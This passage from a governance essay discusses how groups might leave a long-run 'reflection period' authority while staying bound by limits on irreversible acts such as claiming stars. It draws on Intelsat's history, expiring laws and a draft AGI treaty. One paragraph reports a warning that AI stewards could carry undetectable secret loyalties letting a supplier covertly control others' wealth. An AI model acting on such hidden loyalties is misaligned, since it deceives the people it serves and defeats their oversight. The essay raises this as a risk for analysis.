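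This is free-riding, as with treaties, but distance does not prevent it. A country benefits when its neighbours stop polluting a sea only if it shares that sea. But a group can value happy worlds it will never visit, so it could move to the far side of the galaxy and still be glad that others were providing the resources for them.

The mountain province might not want these worlds. Staying would then mean giving up something worth 10 for nothing in return, so leaving could hardly be called free-riding. But the other groups would lose just as much from its departure, and they might not believe that it didn't want the worlds. A group that did share the aim could pretend otherwise, or change its own values to avoid contributing, a possibility that Forethought takes seriously.

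The groups could sign a contract that took effect only if everyone joined. But if each of the hundred groups were 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign would be only about 37 per cent. A contract that needed ninety signatures could take effect despite up to ten refusals, but each group might then hope that ninety others would sign so that it didn't have to.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore want many people to share power under governments that can tax them. They think a fairly small number of governments might work, but warn against a future with millions of independent states and no way to make them contribute. On the mountain province's figures, one departure would remove about 0.03 per cent of the resources for a shared aim, and a thousand similar departures would remove 30 per cent.

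In some of their models, many groups that cannot coordinate spend less on shared aims than a single dictator would. A dictator with a whole galaxy soon satisfies all personal wishes and has plenty left for shared aims, while a hundred groups with a star each may still have private wishes to satisfy. The comparison covers only spending, not how they treat people, but it shows why breaking up a world authority could disappoint even those who disliked it.

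The result depends on how people make such choices. Many people today give roughly the same share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If future groups behaved like this, coordinating would not lead them to give more, and a group that left might keep giving the same share. Shared aims can also be bad, as in the paper's example of people who all want to punish wrongdoers too harshly. In that case, it would be better if some of them left and spent their money on monuments.

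A government could tax a settlement on Mars while the two still traded, so the settlers could leave its jurisdiction without leaving every shared project. Settlers around another star would contribute only if they chose to. They might choose to if they believed many similar groups elsewhere were reasoning the same way, because each group would then see its own choice as evidence of what the others would do. Forethought thinks this could be a powerful reason to contribute, but it works only for people who accept a disputed theory of decision-making, and nobody on Earth could make the settlers accept that theory.

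## Can a right to leave be limited so that nothing irreversible follows?

The simplest compromise would let groups leave the discussion and the jurisdiction but still hold them to the limits on irreversible actions. The mountain province would have most of what people usually want from independence, and everyone else would keep a say in what happens to the galaxy.

Such a right would also partly respect people's consciences. Kukathas thinks people need to choose their own ends less than they need to avoid being forced to "become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023) uses this passage to explain why MacAskill's plans for the long-run future make some people so angry. A province outside the jurisdiction would neither pay for the reflection nor take part in it, so its people would hardly be implicated.

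But the ban would still stop them from doing what they may believe God commands. Schliesser points out that preserving a plurality of values, as MacAskill wants, is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded about their own. Under the limited right to leave, such people would be tolerated in everything except the act that may matter most to them. Banning that act is still easier to defend than forcing them to pray to another god, because settling the stars uses up something that other people want too.

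### Who decides what is irreversible?

Officials would have to decide which of the province's projects broke the limits, and that would give them much of the authority that leaving was supposed to check. If they defined "irreversible" broadly enough, they could take back nearly every power the province had escaped. They could not close its schools directly, but they could rule that a new curriculum fixed children's beliefs for good. They could also ban a power station because the same reactor might drive a starship.

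MacAskill hopes to assure everyone that locking in one set of values is "off the table", so that nobody races to do it first. Schliesser objects that this means legislating for humanity without authority or consent from the people alive now, let alone from future people. A province that never agreed to the reflection could object to every ruling on the same grounds.

Even honest and skilful judges would give departing groups plenty to complain about. Suppose independent groups propose 1,000 large projects, of which 10 really are irreversible. The judges recognise 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and mistakenly ban 5 per cent of the harmless ones:

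*harmless projects banned = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50*

*dangerous projects banned = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10*

About five out of every six groups the judges turned down would be right to object. Corrupt judges could hide their abuses among so many honest mistakes. More lenient judges would ban fewer harmless projects, but allowing one starship might do more damage than cancelling fifty power stations.

A fixed list of banned acts would leave less room for abuse. It might ban travel to other stars, self-copying probes and AI systems that enforce a constitution forever, and allow everything else. But it would miss any danger its drafters had not thought of. Letting later officials add to the list would give them the power it was meant to deny them, and the alternative is to leave it unchanged for thousands of years.

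The judges' powers could also be mostly temporary. They might suspend a project for a year on suspicion, while a permanent ban would need the agreement of most provinces. If Christiano is right that a year's delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth, even many mistaken suspensions would reduce it very little. But a woman of 80 waiting for a treatment for ageing could die before the suspensions ended.

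### The lock-in paradox

A list that nobody can change is itself a form of lock-in. MacAskill accepts some lock-in because he thinks people must fix a few things to keep the rest open, which he calls the lock-in paradox. In passages that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes, he argues that otherwise the ideologies that built the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all others.

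Democracies face a small version of this paradox. Voters can change nearly any law, but many constitutions make it very hard to abolish elections, so that voters can keep changing the other laws. A limited right to leave would need at least two fixed rules of this kind, one preventing the authority from repealing the right and another preventing any group from removing its limits.

Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. One power could take over and enforce its own values forever, or competition could gradually make the fittest values common everywhere. A restraint on irreversible acts is supposed to hold back this competitive process, but the body enforcing the restraint could become the power that imposes its values forever. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central bodies regulated competition than if nobody did.

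The limited right to leave partly addresses his concern, because the central body would not run schools, courts or churches in the provinces that had left. It would regulate only a small part of the competition between groups, though that part would include the most powerful technology.

What people make permanent also matters. A rule that nobody may claim a star without wide agreement leaves people free to reach any conclusion about what the stars are for, while a rule that the stars must remain wild settles that question in advance. Even the first rule favors people who want the stars left alone, because they get their way for as long as everyone else is still arguing.

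### Deliberating apart

Christiano's "decoupling" proposal would protect groups from one another without anyone having to judge their projects. In his 2021 post, Alice and Bob want to work out what they value, but each fears falling behind the other while they do. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage.

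Alice and Bob could instead each hand the competition over to an AI system that makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. They could then think for as long as they liked before telling their systems what to do with the proceeds. Christiano treats a pause as the special case in which people finish deliberating before they start competing.

This would prevent an authority from simply waiting until a slow or stubborn group no longer mattered. If the mountain province's wealth grew by 1 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 5, after fifty years its share of the world's wealth would be only about 14 per cent of what it had been:

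*(1.01 ÷ 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14*

A good AI steward could keep the province's investments growing at the same rate as everyone else's while its people farmed and prayed.

The province would have to trust the steward, though. If it could not build one, it would have to buy one from outside. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, so an authority that supplied the steward might secretly control the province's wealth.

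Decoupling would not by itself prevent irreversible acts either, since systems competing on behalf of their owners might race one another to the stars. Christiano considered binding commitments to respect property, divide up the cosmos and never go to war. He found it hard to see how people could understand the situation well enough to agree on the division directly, so they might need to agree on a way to decide it later. Somebody would then have to run that process and interpret its rules.

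Slow deliberators could also miss their chance of a fair bargain. Alice and Bob both have good reason to promise each other respect while neither knows who will end up stronger, but the stronger one has much less reason to do so once they know. Christiano suggests making a minimal agreement early, such as one to divide resources later in the way the two would have agreed to if neither had seen the outcome. He admits this is a pretty weird idea.

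A promise to keep every group's share constant would be simpler, but it would preserve whatever inequality existed when the groups signed. The mountain province would keep its 0.03 per cent even if its population grew tenfold.

Groups that separate to think may also find it hard to come back together. Each might suspect that the other had become hostile while they were apart, and could not easily check. They could share records of what they had done in that time. But Christiano doubts there is a clean way to keep people from manipulating one another, because they use the same conversations to learn and to persuade.

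### Agreements that expire

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary through reauthorisation clauses. A law or institution would end after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renewed it, so officials could not make it permanent simply by doing nothing. He thinks this suits decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, including how to use the resources of space.

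In a 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson concluded that one generation has no right to bind another. MacAskill quotes a version in which every law naturally expires after 19 years, while the version in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson* gives 34. Jefferson anticipated the objection that each generation can repeal any law it dislikes, and answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent".

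Suppose any change to the law needs 60 per cent of the vote. Then 41 per cent of voters can keep a permanent law in force, even if everyone else wants it repealed. But if the law expires unless 60 per cent vote to renew it, 41 per cent can end it. An expiry date therefore shifts the advantage from the law's supporters to its opponents.

For a restraint on irreversible acts, that could be too great an advantage. Over 10,000 years, with a vote every 20 years, supporters would have to win 500 votes in a row. Even if they had a 99 per cent chance each time, they would almost certainly lose one:

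*0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007*

To have an even chance of winning them all, they would need about a 99.86 per cent chance in each vote.

MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in "subjective" time, so that a law would expire after computers had done a set amount of work. This makes some sense if AI does most of the thinking. But an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would get through 20 years of thought in about ten and a half minutes, and people could not hold a serious vote that often.

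### Intelsat's temporary terms

MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the network alone but wanted a quick diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, then realised that they lacked the technology.

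Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the bargain the United States and its allies reached in 1964. The United States received 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company managed the satellite system. In return, the allies got a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could hope for better terms later.

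The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required a committee of members to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference, and governments would aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970.

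The governments also fixed a few principles in advance so that they could safely leave the rest open, which was the lock-in paradox on a small scale. For example, the permanent organisation had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to help shape its policy.

The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, three years later than planned. By using their voice, the allies had gained more influence, because the agreement capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company. They could also act alone more easily, because it created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the temporary terms had not allowed.

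However, the temporary agreement had no real end date, because Article XV kept it in force until its replacement took effect. This kept the satellites running while governments argued, but it also let anyone who preferred the old terms benefit from delay. Forethought reports that the American negotiators had wanted the temporary period to last as long as possible. If the Americans had rejected every proposal, the allies could have stayed on the old terms or left.

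A member could leave on only three months' notice, and nobody's long-run future depended on whether it did. A departing member had to pay what it owed and a share of the future costs of contracts already signed. If the two sides could not agree on the amount, the committee decided it. The United States could not set the amount alone, because the UK Treaty Series text required support from members with at least another 12.5 per cent of the votes. United Nations treaty records show that the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice under the permanent agreement on 10 September 1976 and had left by 10 December.

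In Intelsat, the United States agreed to weaker terms later partly because it expected its position to weaken. During a reflection period, by contrast, an authority with improving AI and obedient robot soldiers could expect to be stronger at every renegotiation, so it could promise to renegotiate and give up very little. Its members would have to secure most of what they wanted at the start.

MacAskill has adapted Intelsat's approach to AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his draft treaty for a project led by the United States and its allies. Permanent terms would replace the treaty's temporary ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He considers the details almost certainly wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

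Under this draft, a country outside the project could keep its own laws and still receive a share of the profits, access to some AI models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it could not train very large AI models without permission. This is close to a right to leave the project's jurisdiction while remaining bound by its limit on AI training.

The problem of who decides arises here too. The project could change the size of model that needed permission, and a two-thirds vote would decide whether an outside country was "in good standing". The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founding members 15 per cent between them, just enough to win that vote. Together they could cut an outside country off from all AI-related trade without anyone else's agreement, even if that country was their main competitor.

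### Limits on claiming space

Claims to the stars are harder to reverse than any other consequence of leaving, and MacAskill has proposed several ways to limit them. Governments could ban anyone from owning certain kinds or amounts of resources in space, or require that many countries approve before anyone uses them. They could also add a clause to new laws and treaties making travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, since governments do not expect to need such travel soon.

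He thinks that without limits, whoever takes resources first will probably keep them. Limits would protect people who wait from people who leave. They should also bind the authority, which could otherwise claim the stars in humanity's name and then refuse to discuss what to do with them.

Some of the limits in Forethought's essay would take effect only once a condition was met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a limit more readily than an immediate ban, but it could come too late. If the space economy doubled every year from that point while Earth's stayed the same size, it would catch up in less than seven years. Inspectors would have to start work just as the companies they were inspecting became extremely powerful.

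MacAskill also suggests allowing trips beyond the solar system if inspectors confirm that the purpose is scientific. This would let astronomers continue their work, but a self-copying probe could study a star and claim it on the same visit. Even if a mission's purpose was scientific at launch, its owners might change that purpose later if they could send it new software.

New rules for space have some political support. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, finds that Russia, China and the European Union have all called for more international governance of space, and that even the United States has long argued for more regulation. According to a slide presentation by O'Brien, a United Nations working group has a mandate until 2027 to study the use of space resources and assess whether governments need further international agreements. But it is much harder to agree on who may own a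 star than on the need for rules.

Groups would also find it easier to obey the limits if they lost nothing by waiting. The draft AI treaty promises countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources. Suppose the authority similarly promises to reserve 30 million stars for the mountain province, and the province thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the authority will keep its promise. Waiting is then worth 15 million stars on average. If a secret launch has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 million stars, it is worth only 10 million on average, so the province has reason to wait.

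If the province's trust falls to 20 per cent, waiting is worth 6 million stars and launching looks better. A believer who feels commanded to go might not calculate like this, but most groups would care whether the authority kept its word. Every unfair ruling on a harmless project would therefore make the restraint a little harder to maintain.

### Notice, return and children

A long notice period would prevent a group from leaving by surprise. The Antarctic mining protocol already makes states wait years before they can leave. If a province wanted only its own laws, the wait would give inspectors time to learn where its laboratories were and what work was done there. The wait would help much less if the province could expel the inspectors on the first day of independence, so their access would have to continue after that.

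A right of return would make leaving itself reversible. If independence turned out badly, the province could rejoin, so its people would not have to defend a mistake. The province might abuse this right by leaving whenever a large bill was due and returning once others had paid it, though Intelsat's rule about existing contracts would discourage that. A right of return would also be of little use to the crew of a starship forty years from home.

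The province's children could have their own right to leave at 18, with their journey paid for and enough money to start again. This would stop the province from using poverty to keep them there. It would not help a child whose upbringing had kept her from ever wanting to leave, which was Okin's worry, let alone a child whose parents had used technology to make her find doubt disgusting.

Christiano leans towards "paternalistic" limits on some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, because he worries about people locking in a mistaken view. A limit on permanently fixing children's beliefs would keep their right to leave meaningful. It would also let outsiders interfere in family life, which a religious community would probably resent more than any tax. The case for interfering is unusually strong here because the child cannot consent to the change and could not undo it later.

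### An exit or an end date?

An end date's great advantage over exit is that people do not need anywhere to go. When an authority's mandate expires, a farmer with no savings is as free of it as a rich province with its own spaceport. If the authority governs everyone, an end date might be the only check available to most people.

But it would do little for a permanent minority. If nine-tenths of the world renewed the reflection period every time, the mountain province would never be free of it. A right to leave would let the province go without having to persuade the majority.

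An end date also frees everyone at once, including the groups most eager to launch. Madison made a similar objection to Jefferson's proposal that laws should expire. He thought that unless lawmakers renewed laws well before they expired, most property rights would lapse and people would struggle violently over what should replace them.

In a reflection period, the struggle could begin before the deadline. If the limits might end in year 20, a group that secretly built its ships in year 19 would have a head start, so its rivals would want theirs ready in year 18. If only one province left, its neighbours would also be frightened, but they would still be bound by the limits and could discuss how to respond.

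One way to get some of both benefits would be to have the provinces renew the authority's leaders and budget every 20 years, but set no end date for the ban. If the provinces refused, a caretaker with fewer powers would enforce the ban until they agreed on a replacement, much as Article XV kept Intelsat's old terms in force. But the caretaker would still need inspectors and some means of stopping a launch, so the provinces could never vote away the most dangerous power.

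### The mountain province leaves

Suppose the world adopts all of these measures. The mountain province votes to leave the jurisdiction, waits ten years and pays its share of existing contracts. Inspectors stay, the children get their paid journeys, and the authority reserves 30 million stars for the province. Seven judges, chosen by lot from other provinces, rule on what it may build.

For forty years, this works well. The authority has no say over the province's schools or taxes. Every year a few hundred young people leave, and some come back. Philosophers elsewhere start reading the province's theologians, who have found a mistake in a widely accepted argument.

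Then the province starts building a bank of powerful lasers in orbit. Its engineers say the lasers will push cargo to Mars. The lasers would do this very well, but they could also push small probes towards other stars. Inspectors can examine every part but cannot tell which use the province intends, because the machine would be the same in either case until launch day.

Three of the judges think the project is harmless, three think it is dangerous, and one is unsure. They suspend it for a year to learn more, which is reasonable. A year later they know little more, so they suspend it again. After sixteen suspensions, the province is in effect under a permanent ban that most provinces never voted for. It has also lost the Mars trade to competitors, including companies from two of the judges' own provinces.

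The province no longer believes it will ever receive its stars. The authority's mandate is due for renewal in four years, and other provinces have quietly started designing lasers in case the vote fails. The province finishes its own and orders the inspectors out.

The design fails here because none of its rules can put the inspectors back. If the authority is strong enough to return them by force, it could have taken over the province's schools at any time, and only its good behaviour prevented this. If it is not strong enough, the future of the galaxy depends on whether the province is telling the truth about the lasers. If a league of provinces controlled the troops instead, no single group of officials could misuse them. But the league would need most of its members to agree quickly, and those with their own lasers might prefer to wait.

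If the reflection lasted five years, the judges could suspend the lasers until it ended, and the province would lose five years of trade. Over ten thousand years, the judges would have to rule on thousands of such machines, and the province would have good reason to think a temporary suspension would never end.
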